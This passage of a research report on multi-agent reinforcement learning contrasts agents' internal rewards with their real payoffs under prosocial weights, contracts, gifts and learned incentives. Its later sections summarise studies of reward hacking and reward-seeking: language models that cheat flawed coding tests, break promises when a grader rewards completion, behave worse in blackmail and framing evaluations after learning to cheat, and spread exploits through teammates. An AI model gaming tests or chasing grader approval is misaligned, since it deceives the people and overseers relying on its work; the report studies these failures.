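In all three games, a lone cooperator's internal reward is 2 and a lone defector's is 3. In the second game, for example, the cooperator's is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 3.5 = 2. A Q-learning agent updates its estimates using only these internal rewards, so it would learn the same way in each game, even though a lone cooperator's outside payoff is 2 in one game and 0 in another.

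The second premise therefore follows from arithmetic alone, because an agent's internal reward always equals whatever payoff somebody assigns it plus some shaping term. The agent's behavior narrows down the payoff and shaping term even less than its internal reward does, since doubling every reward or adding a potential-based term leaves the best policy unchanged.

The first premise is true of a learner that receives a single number, but some agents receive more. Agents with a guilt penalty observe everyone's payoffs to calculate the penalty. A designer can also train one part of an agent on its payoff and another part on the total, as one of the methods below does. The split then exists inside the agent, but only because the designer had already chosen which input to call the payoff.

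The conclusion holds only if the experimenter observes a single game. Suppose the experimenter moves the three kinds of agent, with prosocial weights of 0, 0.25 and 0.4, to a new game in which an action lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. With a weight of α, the action changes the agent's internal reward by 2α − (1 − α), or 3α − 1. The changes are −1, −0.25 and 0.2 respectively, so only the agents with a weight of 0.4 learn to take the action. The experimenter has to keep each agent's reward rule and let the agent learn again in the new game, because an agent with a fixed policy may only be repeating what it learned in the first.

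Even this experiment can find an agent's prosocial weight only after someone has specified what the agent and its partner each receive in the new game. It can't determine what should count as receiving something. Where the reward signal is produced doesn't settle that either, since an animal's brain produces the signals for both food and company. The distinction between reward and payoff depends on how people or processes outside the agent use the numbers, and three fields have drawn it in different ways.

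### Payoffs that include everything

In standard game theory, a payoff already includes everything a player cares about. If a player is pleased when its partner does well, its payoff reflects that. By this definition, two agents that each put a weight of 0.45 on the other's payoff are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A lone cooperator's payoff becomes 2.25 and a lone defector's becomes 2.75, and each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

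Internal rewards are the right payoffs to use for predicting behavior, and earlier sections used them to find the equilibria of shaped agents. Using them also makes clear that agents that cooperate because of a large prosocial weight are playing a different game from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their behavior therefore doesn't show that cooperation is rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though this is often claimed.

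But a table that contains only these all-inclusive numbers no longer shows that the exploited cooperator receives nothing. A designer who judges the group by the fruit it collects needs that information too. Even researchers who start from the standard definition may need a second one. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define a game by each player's utility in every outcome, but to study agents that share their payoffs by contract, they also require "a common currency equally valued by all players". An agent can hand over apples or money, but not its pleasure at a partner's success.

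### The given game and the effective game

Social psychologists have long distinguished people's immediate self-centered preferences from the preferences they act on after considering the other person. Interdependence theory represents the first with a "given" matrix and the second with an "effective" matrix. Thibaut and Kelley first formulated the theory in 1959 and stated it more fully in 1978, according to the chapter *Interdependence theory*. *Genuine Giving or Selfish Sacrifice* (2003) gives the example of Peter, whose friends invite him to watch football at the pub on his partner Jane's birthday. He prefers the football in the given matrix but may prefer to stay with Jane in the effective one.

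*Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983) works through an example of a couple whose shared apartment needs cleaning. Each cell shows his satisfaction first, then hers.

| | Given matrix | Effective matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 3, 5 | 8, 8 |
| Only he cleans | −6, 3 | −5, 0 |
| Only she cleans | 8, 2 | 6, 1 |
| Neither cleans | −1, −5 | 1, −4 |

In the given matrix, he does better by not cleaning, whatever she does, and her best reply is to clean alone. After each considers the other's feelings, he prefers cleaning with her (8) to leaving it to her (6), and the only equilibrium is for both to clean.

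Designers of artificial agents have borrowed this distinction directly. McKee and colleagues, whose agents have a target angle for dividing payoffs, call the game's payoffs the given matrix and the agents' internal rewards the effective matrix. They also show that an altruist that counts only the other player's payoff and a competitor that counts only its lead over the other player have different dominant actions under the same given matrix.

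The first table is much harder to fill in for people. Kelley and Thibaut's given matrix already includes personal needs and skills, such as how much someone dislikes cleaning, so it isn't a record of external results. In 1979, Kelley tried to measure both tables by asking 96 students to rate events in their relationships, once for a partner with no preferences and once for a partner with clear ones. Borden objects that the two sets of ratings describe two different given situations, not a given matrix and an effective one. A person may also come to enjoy an activity after many good experiences with a partner, and it is then unclear whether they are still adjusting a selfish preference or now have a new one.

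The theory also assumes that everybody starts from a selfish impulse, as *Are there cross cultural differences in the transformation of motivation process* (2024) points out. If somebody's first impulse is to think of the relationship, there is no earlier table of selfish payoffs to find. These problems don't arise for most artificial agents, because the payoff table exists before the designer adds anything to it. They could arise for an agent that has learned some concern for others from human writing before its designer gives it any reward.

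### Material payoff and subjective utility

Economists who study the evolution of preferences model both the subjective utility people use to choose actions and the resulting material payoffs, which determine which preferences spread. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this approach in 1992. Subjective utility corresponds to an animal's reward function, and material payoff corresponds to its fitness. A preference that ignores material payoff can still spread if it changes how others behave. For example, someone known to resent unfair offers may receive better ones.

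Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked in 2013 which preferences survive when people can't see one another's motives but are more likely than chance to meet others like themselves. Their answer is a mixture of self-interest and a moral question, "what would I get if we both did this?":

utility = (1 − κ) · (own material payoff) + κ · (own material payoff if the other acted the same way)

The weight κ depends on how strongly people tend to be matched with others of their own type. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a defector has a utility of 3κ, and defecting against a cooperator has a utility of 5 − 4κ. If κ is above one half, cooperating gives higher utility whatever the other player does. A person with κ at 0.6 who cooperates with a defector has a utility of 1.8 but a material payoff of 0, and the material payoff determines which preferences spread.

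Material payoff is whatever selection acts on, so identifying it doesn't require guessing at anyone's first impulse, as the given matrix does. With artificial agents, though, there may be no selection, or the designer may choose what it acts on. In either case, the designer still has to specify the payoff.

### Three questions to ask

A designer can do so by asking about the uses of a number rather than its nature.

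- Which number counts as success? Payoffs are what the owner, the designer or a selection process uses to judge how an agent did. Liu, Singh and colleagues drew this line when they separated the reward that judges a team from the reward that guides each agent.
- Does giving cost the giver? If one agent's gain is another's loss, some payoff has changed hands. If reward appears in one agent's account without leaving any other, somebody has either added a shaping term or paid a subsidy.
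- Does the motive go with the agent into another game? A guilt penalty belongs to the agent and comes along. A rule that pays everyone 1 for pulling weeds belongs to the orchard and stays there.

The answers can point in different directions, which is why some arrangements are hard to classify.

### A weight of 0.4 and a transfer of 40%

Two agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma might each have a prosocial weight of 0.4. Or they might each be selfish but bound by a contract to hand over 40% of whatever they receive. Take a round in which one cooperates and the other defects:

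| | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from the game | 0 | 5 |
| Internal reward, weight of 0.4 | 2 | 3 |
| What the agent holds, weight of 0.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Internal reward, 40% transfer | 2 | 3 |
| What the agent holds, 40% transfer | 2 | 3 |

The internal rewards match in every outcome, so the agents learn the same behavior, but their actual payoffs can differ. At a share of exactly 0.4, an agent is indifferent between cooperating with a cooperator and exploiting it, and a slightly larger share makes it prefer to cooperate. If each agent has to pay 1 a round for electricity, an exploited cooperator with the contract makes a profit of 1, while one with the prosocial weight makes a loss of 1 despite receiving the same internal reward.

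The two arrangements also differ when only one agent adopts them. An agent with a prosocial weight of 0.4 cooperates with a selfish defector and gets nothing, while the defector gets 5. An agent that instead promises 40% of its payoff still does best by defecting, because it keeps the same fraction of whatever it earns. The promise changes the other agent's incentives. Against a defector, that agent now gets 0.4 × 5 = 2 by cooperating and 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 by defecting, so it cooperates. The giver ends up with 3 and the recipient with 2, both more than the 1 each would get from mutual defection. Willis and colleagues note the apparent paradox that giving payoff away can leave the giver better off.

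### How much payoff must change hands

Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest share of its own payoff that each agent can keep, with the rest going to the other agents, such that cooperation is the better choice whatever the others do. It is 0.6 for the Prisoner's Dilemma above and 0.75 for a version with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In that version, cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. An agent that keeps a share s of its payoff and receives 1 − s of its partner's therefore loses s by cooperating and gains 3(1 − s). The two are equal when s is 0.75.

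This standard is stricter than Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level, which is 0 for the Stag Hunt even though an agent that expects its partner to forage does better by foraging too. Willis and colleagues want to remove that reason to forage. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, their level for the Stag Hunt is two thirds. The remaining third is the prosocial weight that was enough for the same payoffs in an earlier section.

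If every agent must share equally with all the others, the share of its own payoff that each can keep falls quickly as the group grows. Suppose each cooperator gives up 1 so that the others gain 3 in total. Then each of n agents can keep at most 3/(n + 2) of its payoff without making defection more rewarding than cooperation. That is three fifths for three agents, a quarter for ten and a tenth for 28.

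Agents can sometimes share less of their payoffs if they share only with those whose cooperation helps them. Suppose the agents stand in a ring and each one's cooperation helps only the next agent. Equal sharing gives most of the shared payoff to agents that did not contribute to it. If each agent instead shares only with the one before it, giving up a quarter of its payoff is enough to support cooperation, however large the ring is. When every agent affects every other equally, choosing recipients this way doesn't reduce the amount needed, and agents in a large group have to share almost all of their payoffs.

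Willis and colleagues wrote a program that finds the best set of payments for any such game. In one test it took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for 17. The time roughly tripled with each extra player, so the program suits small groups or games with a simple structure.

The contracts have to be binding, because a defector that has just received 5 would rather keep it all. Willis and colleagues mention courts, reputation and contracts that run as computer code as ways to enforce them. Agents must also want to sign. In Chicken, where defecting is the better move only if the other player cooperates, an agent that is sure its partner will cooperate expects 4 from defecting and would get 3 under the contract, so it has no reason to agree. A group that has learned to cooperate can also harm everyone else, as when firms collude on prices.

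### Where does the extra reward come from?

Willis and colleagues complain that reward shaping "often does not explain where the additional rewards come from" and relies on agents being disposed to care. They argue that a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt such a motive. They also complain that Apt and Schäfer's method adds part of the group's total payoff to every player's payoff without specifying who provides it.

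If one designer owns all the agents, nobody has to fund the extra reward, because it is only a number in a training program and can't be spent. The designer also doesn't have to persuade any agent to accept a prosocial weight. If the orchard robots belong to one farm, the farmer cares about the total harvest, not which basket it is in.

The complaint has more force when the agents belong to different owners. An owner deciding whether to install a prosocial weight will look at the payoff the agent earns, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma an agent that always cooperates earns 0 from every meeting with a defector. But Peysakhovich and Lerer showed that in a Stag Hunt one prosocial agent can increase its own payoff by getting a selfish partner to cooperate, so a self-interested owner could sensibly want one. The single-round Prisoner's Dilemma has no such benefit, and a contract that binds both sides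 is a better option there.

Experiments show little of the difference between the reward inside an agent and the payoff outside it. Willis and colleagues' later study estimated self-interest levels by training agents on Commons Harvest and Clean Up. The study describes agents that exchange rewards by contract, while an earlier section of this report described the same runs as a way of estimating a prosocial weight. Both descriptions are fair because the formula that mixes the rewards is the same.

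Whether the exchange is a real transfer or a prosocial weight matters most to the agent that became a full-time cleaner. When agents kept a quarter of their own reward, the groups in Clean Up collected an average of 4,613. Suppose six agents harvested equal shares of that while the seventh cleaned. With a real transfer, the cleaner ends up with about 577 and each harvester with about 673. With a prosocial weight, each harvester has about 769 and the cleaner has nothing. The difference doesn't matter to a farmer who owns all seven agents, but it does if each agent has a different owner. It also matters to the fishing nations to which Willis and colleagues suggest applying the method by having them share part of their profits.

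### Gifts between agents

Agents can also decide for themselves when to pass on reward. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a gift action to a version of Harvest with ten agents. A gift was worth 1 and was divided equally among all the agents within range of a beam. Agents could also use a second beam to tag others, which removed them from the game for 25 steps. The researchers compared three rules:

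- Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost 1 for each gift.
- Under the fixed-budget rule, each agent had 40 to give away per episode. It couldn't keep any of this for itself, and giving cost it nothing.
- Under the replenishable rule, each agent earned 1 of gift budget for every two apples it picked.

These differ on the second question. A zero-sum gift moves reward from one agent to another without changing the total, while the budgets add new reward to the game. Lupu and Precup compare the fixed budget to the incentives a government might offer companies. The comparison is apt, but it leaves open whether anyone actually pays for the gifts. If the operator of the orchard pays them out, they are a subsidy that the recipients hold. If they exist only in the training program, they are shaping terms that the agents happen to hand out themselves.

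The zero-sum rule was also the only one that made much difference. Groups without gifts, and groups with either kind of budget, collapsed from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500, as they stripped the apples as fast as they could. They recovered by tagging one another often enough to reduce the number of harvesters. Groups with zero-sum gifts dipped only briefly and reached their best results nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

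Lupu and Precup attribute this result mostly to tagging that the agents learned early in training, rather than to generosity. Agents pick many actions at random at that stage, so they sometimes give by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, an accidental gift reduces the giver's reward by 1, but only if another agent is in range. The agents apparently learned to tag whoever was in front of them to avoid this loss, so they aimed well by the time the group needed tagging to protect the apples. Gifts became rare under all three rules, since an agent does better by accepting gifts than by making them.

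Lupu and Precup also came close to asking the third question. They took the trained agents and switched off both beams without further training. For a while, agents from the zero-sum groups were more restrained than the others and sometimes left isolated apples alone. But by the end of training, agents from every group harvested greedily. Any restraint the agents had learned didn't last, and the apples had kept growing mostly because the game removed tagged agents.

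### Incentives that agents learn to give

A gift action is hard to learn to use well because its benefit arrives late. The recipient behaves differently only after it has learned from the gift, which may take several episodes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* by giving each agent two parts. The policy chooses ordinary actions and learns from the agent's payoff plus any incentives the agent receives. A separate network, the incentive function, takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs a reward for each of them.

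In each round of training, the agents play and each policy learns from its total reward. The agents then play again with their new policies, and each incentive function changes in the direction that would have improved its own agent's payoff in this second game. The calculation traces an incentive's effect through the recipient's learning step. The incentive function is the part of the agent, mentioned earlier, that learns from the payoff alone, so the training itself separates reward from payoff.

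In the Escape Room, one of the games Yang and colleagues used, an agent that goes through a door gets a reward of 10, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 by moving to the lever and gets nothing from the game for pulling it. Ordinary learners never solved this game. With learned incentives, pairs came close to the best possible total of 9. In a small version of Cleanup with two agents, one learned to clean, and the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

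Suppose the agent at the door gives its partner an incentive of 1.5. The partner's internal reward is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, but its payoff is still −1. The giver's payoff stays at 10, because the penalty for giving applies only to the training of the incentive function. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy shouldn't be penalized for incentives it didn't choose. That is a good reason to train the agents this way, but it doesn't make the incentive a transfer from the giver to its partner. In Cleanup, the penalty had a weight of one ten-thousandth, because a larger one drove the incentives to zero before any agent had learned from them. The rival agents with ordinary gift actions lost the full amount of each gift, so some of the new method's advantage may come from its smaller penalty for giving.

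In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Yang and colleagues set the charge to zero. Payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, −3 for a lone cooperator and 0 for a lone defector. Two agents with incentive functions converged to cooperation, as the researchers had proved they would. But when one of these agents was paired with an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and then defected. The learner kept cooperating because the incentives raised its internal reward, even though its payoff was about −3 a round, worse than if both had defected.

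The learner would have been better off if the incentive had been a real transfer from the giver's payoff. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 in this game, so an incentive of 1.5 is enough to make it cooperate. If the giver had transferred that amount, both would have ended up with −1.5, which is better than mutual defection. The giver would still have had a reason to offer the incentive, since its partner's cooperation raises its payoff by 2. So whether the same learned behavior is exploitation or a fair trade depends on whether the incentive comes out of the giver's payoff. Yang and colleagues say it is an open question how to stop an agent from using incentives to exploit others.

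The answer to the third question is mixed here. The incentive function is part of the giver and would go with it into another game. In Cleanup, the researchers tested the function on scripted partners. For a time it gave more reward to a partner that cleaned successfully than to one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. Later it rewarded the miss as well, probably because the giver's real partner no longer missed. The recipient's incentive comes from outside the recipient and stops when the giver leaves. Because this incentive is external but is not payoff, "inside" and "outside" are poor names for the distinction.

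| Arrangement | Does the giver lose payoff? | What goes with the agent into another game? |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial weight | No, though it may act against its own payoff | The weight |
| Zero-sum gift | Yes | Little, once the gift action is gone |
| Budgeted gift | No | Little, once the gift action is gone |
| Learned incentive | No | The giver's incentive function |
| Contract to share payoff | Yes | Nothing, unless the contract covers the new game |

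### What to report

A designer who wants to know whether a group succeeded has to measure payoffs. Lupu and Precup's main measure of return counts gifts as well as apples. Under the fixed-budget rule, ten agents that never picked an apple but gave away all their gifts would score 40 each, though their payoff would be zero. This didn't happen, because gifts became rare, and the researchers also measured separately how long the apples lasted. Under the zero-sum rule, gifts cancel out, so the average return equals the average number of apples per agent. Yang and colleagues compared their groups in Cleanup by the apples collected, excluding the incentives.

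Adding up internal rewards across the group sometimes gives the right total by luck. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have a weight of 0.4, a round with one cooperator and one defector gives internal rewards of 2 and 3, which have the same sum as the payoffs of 0 and 5. If only the cooperator is prosocial, the internal rewards are 2 and 5, which sum to 7, although the payoffs still sum to 5. Even when the totals match, the internal rewards make a very unequal result look almost even.

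When agents actually transfer payoff to one another, each agent's payoff from the game and its payoff after the transfers both matter. The full-time cleaner in Clean Up would have 0 from the game and 577 after the transfers. Internal reward is also worth recording, since it shows whether the learning algorithm is working.

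## How do shaped rewards miss the intended outcome?

A designer who records payoffs as well as internal rewards can see that a group has gone wrong, but still has to find out why, because each cause needs a different fix. The agents may be collecting bonuses instead of doing the task. The payoffs may have changed since the designer set the incentives, or selfish partners may be exploiting cooperative agents. Agents can also learn to pursue a goal other than the one the reward was meant to represent, and a group can succeed at a goal that leaves somebody out.

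### Collecting the bonus instead of doing the task

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

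Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earned 0.01 for each meter it moved closer to a distant goal and lost nothing for moving away. A lap with a radius of 30 meters would take it 60 meters closer and then 60 meters back, earning it 0.6. Circles of the right size are also very stable on a bicycle, so the agent could keep collecting this reward. A potential-based term would subtract the bonus during the second half of each lap.

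In a team, a bonus can also go to the wrong agent. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, found both problems in Overcooked, a cooking game used to test cooperation. In one kitchen, a counter separates two chefs. The supplier has to pass onions and dishes across it to the cook, who has the pots. The team earns a payoff of 20 only for a soup with three onions, but the cook can start cooking with fewer. The game's built-in bonuses go to the chef who acts: 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when it is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, whatever is in it.

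In 150 test episodes, chefs trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups, all worthless. All but 21 contained a single onion. The cook earns 3 × (3 + 5) = 24 in bonuses for cooking three onions as separate soups. For cooking them together, the cook earns 9 + 5 in bonuses plus half of the delivery payoff, which also totals 24. The cook therefore gained nothing by waiting for a full recipe, and the supplier got no bonus for passing onions.

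Before looking for a better reward, Urgun and Gungor wrote a diagnostic program that replays a recorded moment of the game twice. In one replay a chef acts, for example by picking up a soup, and in the other both chefs stand still. The difference between that chef's internal rewards in the two replays shows whether the reward favors the action. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then used these measurements to rewrite the reward code. The researchers trained new chefs on each version and chose among the versions based only on the team's payoff.

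| Reward | Gain from picking up a worthless soup | Team payoff per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Penalties for worthless soups and incomplete recipes | −0.50 | 0.0 |
| Shared credit for adding useful ingredients | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| Extra credit for the supplier when a correct soup is ready | −0.01 | 128.7 |

The penalties closed the loophole, but chefs who had only them delivered nothing. The chefs began to deliver correct soups when the supplier also received credit.

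Each row of the table comes from one training run. Over five new runs, the final, repaired reward earned the team an average of 87.2, or just over four correct soups per episode. A hand-designed reward that split the built-in bonuses equally between the chefs earned 65.6. A language model that saw the source code and training records, but had no tools, produced a reward that earned 65.1. A model that had the tools but not the diagnostic produced one that earned 37.3. The runs varied widely, and the advantage over the hand-designed reward could be due to chance. With twice as much training, the repaired reward earned 168.0 and the tool-free model's reward earned 163.1, so the repair may mostly have made learning faster.

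Who receives the credit has a much clearer effect. When the researchers gave the hand-designed reward's bonuses only to the chef who acted, keeping the team's total bonus for each event the same, the payoff fell from 65.6 to 0.4. A similar change to the repaired reward also produced a payoff of 0.4, and the number of useful ingredients that reached the pot fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. This matters only for agents that learn from separate rewards, because a team that learns from one total receives the same signal either way.

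The diagnostic also revealed a fault in a foraging game where two agents had to lift each piece of food together. The hand-designed reward used the discounted change in each agent's distance to its nearest food, similar to potential-based shaping. It rewarded an agent for approaching that food even when this took the pair farther from food they could reach together. The repaired reward favored progress towards a common target, and the agents collected all the food in 75% of episodes, up from 43%.

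Urgun and Gungor had to specify for each game what the diagnostic should check, such as which soups were worthless. The diagnostic therefore can't find a loophole the designer hasn't thought to look for. Judging candidates by the team's payoff can show that such a loophole exists, but not where it is.

### When payoffs change and incentives don't

A reward that works in testing can fail later if the payoffs grow, even though the agents still face the same kind of dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a bonus of 2.5 for cooperating is enough, because defecting gains at most 2. If fruit prices double and the payoffs double with them, defecting against a cooperator gains 4, which is more than the bonus. If the payoffs triple, defecting is better whatever the other agent does.

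Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, studied this problem in agents that reward or penalize one another. Payoffs might change because demand shifts, a sensor wears out, or the designer moves the agents from a simulator to real machines. Many learning programs rescale returns to a standard range, which keeps learning steady when payoffs grow. Altmann and colleagues point out in an extended abstract that rescaling doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves the ratio between the incentive and the payoffs unchanged.

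A prosocial weight avoids the problem if all the payoffs change by the same factor. The higher threshold in this Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.4 whether the payoffs are 3 and 5 or 300 and 500, because the weight multiplies the payoffs.

Altmann and colleagues' remedy, DRIVE, bases incentives on differences between payoffs. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest payoff to its neighbors. Each neighbor subtracts that payoff from its own average payoff and sends back the difference. With two agents, the sender adds the difference to its internal reward, and the neighbor subtracts it from its own.

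If one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator, it receives 5 each round while its partner averages 0. The shaping term is then 0 − 5 = −5, which leaves the defector with an internal reward of 0 and the cooperator with 5. Cooperating now earns 3 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 1 against a defector, so it is better in both cases. If all the payoffs grow tenfold, so do the shaping terms. However, a first betrayal brings a smaller penalty. If the partner has averaged 3 until then, the shaping term is about −2, and the defector ends up with about 3, the same as for cooperating.

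The researchers tested DRIVE on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, on Coins with two and four agents, and on a version of Harvest with twelve. They made the payoffs grow steadily, grow in steps, shrink towards zero, or swing up and down. DRIVE kept agents cooperating throughout, apart from brief dips when the swings brought payoffs close to zero. MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, did about as well as DRIVE while payoffs stayed constant. When payoffs changed, cooperation under MATE fell in almost every test, sometimes below the level of ordinary learners. With Yang and colleagues' learned incentives, cooperation held up in four-agent Coins but fell in the other games.

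Some of these comparisons put the rival methods at a disadvantage. MATE's tokens were worth 1, the minimum needed for cooperation at the original payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so any growth in the payoffs would make them too small. Agents with inequity penalties failed to cooperate in that game even before the payoffs changed. Their guilt penalty was 0.05 for each point of lead, so a defector that led by 3 gained 1 from defecting and lost only 0.15 to guilt. The penalty would have had to exceed one third per point to outweigh that gain, so this failure is little evidence of how changing payoffs affects the method.

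DRIVE also has limits that these tests could not expose. The tests changed every agent's payoffs by the same formula, but if prices double for one orchard and not for its neighbor, a difference in payoffs no longer shows who is exploiting whom. DRIVE's formula can also treat ordinary differences in success as exploitation, although Altmann and colleagues say it does not. A robot that picks 5 fruit from its own trees while its neighbor averages 1 gets a reply of −4, even though it has taken nothing from the neighbor.

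### Meeting selfish partners

DRIVE works only if agents take part and report honestly, and a designer who controls one agent can't ensure that the others will. Prosocial weights have the same problem, since a selfish partner can exploit an agent that always cooperates.

Suppose two owners each choose between a selfish agent and one with a prosocial weight of 0.5, then let the agents learn together. The table shows one owner's long-run payoff in each game. The Stag Hunt has payoffs of 2, 1 and −2, and starting beliefs are uniform, as before. The calculation assumes that agents starting on opposite sides of their thresholds end up hunting half the time.

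| Game | This owner's agent | Other agent is selfish | Other agent is prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Selfish | 1 | 5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Prosocial | 0 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | Selfish | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| Stag Hunt | Prosocial | 1.44 | 1.63 |

When agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, their owners face the same dilemma in choosing which agents to use. Each owner does better with a selfish agent whatever the other chooses, but both would prefer the payoff of 3 they would each get from two prosocial agents to the result of two selfish ones. An owner may therefore leave out the prosocial weight while hoping that everyone else includes it. Selection produced the same result in Wang and colleagues' random groups, where individually evolved rewards drifted towards selfishness.

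In the Stag Hunt, a prosocial agent makes joint hunting more likely. Each owner does better by choosing a prosocial agent, whichever kind the other owner chooses, so neither needs a promise from the other.

These figures leave out the early losses from hunting alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a partner may exploit the prosocial agent in any part of a game that is a social dilemma, even if the rest resembles a Stag Hunt.

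For social dilemmas, they recommend looking at strategies that cooperate only under certain conditions, such as reciprocity. A binding contract to share payoffs can also protect a cooperative agent. DRIVE is conditional too, but an owner can program an agent to ignore it. If one of two agents neither sends its payoff nor replies, the exchange stops and both return to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Altmann and colleagues argue that a defector gains no stable advantage by withholding its payoff. With two agents, that is true if the partner keeps learning, because the partner will start to defect too. But if the partner's owner has stopped its training, it would keep cooperating and get nothing in return.

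False reports are harder to handle. An agent with several neighbors counts only the lowest reply, so a single false reply can penalize an agent that has done no harm. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest random audits as a possible remedy.

### What agents learn from a reward

Even if a reward is correct throughout training, an agent may not learn to pursue the goal the reward was meant to represent. A learning algorithm makes rewarded behavior more likely, but several goals can produce the same behavior. In one experiment, an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. Similarly, an orchard robot with a prosocial weight might learn to help its partner, to keep the channel clear, or to increase the fruit count its partner reports. The robot would earn the same reward with any of these goals as long as clearing the channel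 is the only way to help and the reports are accurate.

A language model's goal could be to win the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that tries to do what the developer wants, so the developer can't tell them apart by their scores.

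One objection is that agents trained with rewards don't necessarily care about reward. Højmark and colleagues agree that a model can reliably earn high rewards without a concept of reward, and they call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior. An orchard robot that learns a table of Q-values has no such beliefs. Another objection is that more varied training should correct a wrong goal, as moving the coin around would teach the agent that running right is not enough. But this may not work on reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward in each new situation will still earn full reward.

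Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about the grader by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

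The tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training had apparently made the model more responsive to what it believed would earn reward. The tests covered coding, where training relies heavily on automatic grading, so models may respond less to the grader in other settings.

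Models may learn more worrying behavior from a flawed reward. Exploiting such a flaw to earn reward without doing the task is called reward hacking. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems whose tests were wrong but easy to cheat. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated evaluations, including ones with opportunities to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes did not get worse in this way.

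Jose and Stastny also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still learned to cheat, but its scores on the other tests were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. One explanation is that a model with permission doesn't learn to associate its own behavior with misconduct. But Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from this method in the models they tested. Putting the message in about 56,000 invented documents that the model saw earlier also failed. The model spoke favorably of reward hacking, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents.

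Teaching a model good principles first doesn't prevent the problem either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation. They then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. When the model hadn't first been taught the rules, this training raised its rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks from 3% to 38%. Models that had learned the rules also learned to cheat, even when they were still rewarded for following the rules. However, they still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the coding problems.

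All of these experiments used deliberately flawed rewards or models without safety training, so they show what can happen rather than how often it does. The most reliable remedy in these experiments was fixing the loopholes before training.

### When an exploit spreads through a team

In a team, an agent can pick up an exploit that its own training never rewarded. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models on flawed coding tests until the models cheated. They then showed these models' code to other models as examples from a teammate. After seeing ten examples from one such model, Claude Opus 4.7 used the exploit in 85% of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 used it in 0.4%.

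The exploit also spread through shared memory and written plans. Across a full set of tasks, honest solutions usually diluted it as models passed code along a chain. On hard tasks, where few honest solutions were available, it sometimes persisted after the original cheater left the team. In one chain it became more common, and models added more persuasive justifications for it to the code.

A team of coding agents that cheats can look successful if its objective is to pass as many tests as possible. Hu and colleagues found that a coordinator that never cheated could still favor cheating agents when assigning work. Having the coder or a separate agent review the code reduced the number of exploits the team delivered, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

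### Cooperation that harms outsiders

The coding teams failed the people who needed working programs. A group can also achieve exactly what its designer asked for and still harm people left out of the team objective.

Suppose two orchards can each charge 2 or 3 for a crate of fruit and have no costs. Of 100 buyers, 80 value a crate at 4 and 20 value it at 2.5. Each buyer wants one crate and buys from the cheaper seller, and the buyers split evenly if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge 2, each earns 100. If both charge 3, the 20 buyers who value a crate at 2.5 buy nothing, and each seller earns 120. But if one charges 2 while the other charges 3, the cheaper seller earns 200 and the other earns nothing. For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation means keeping the price high.

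| | Sellers' total payoff | Buyers' total gain | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 2 | 200 | 170 | 370 |
| Both charge 3 | 240 | 80 | 320 |

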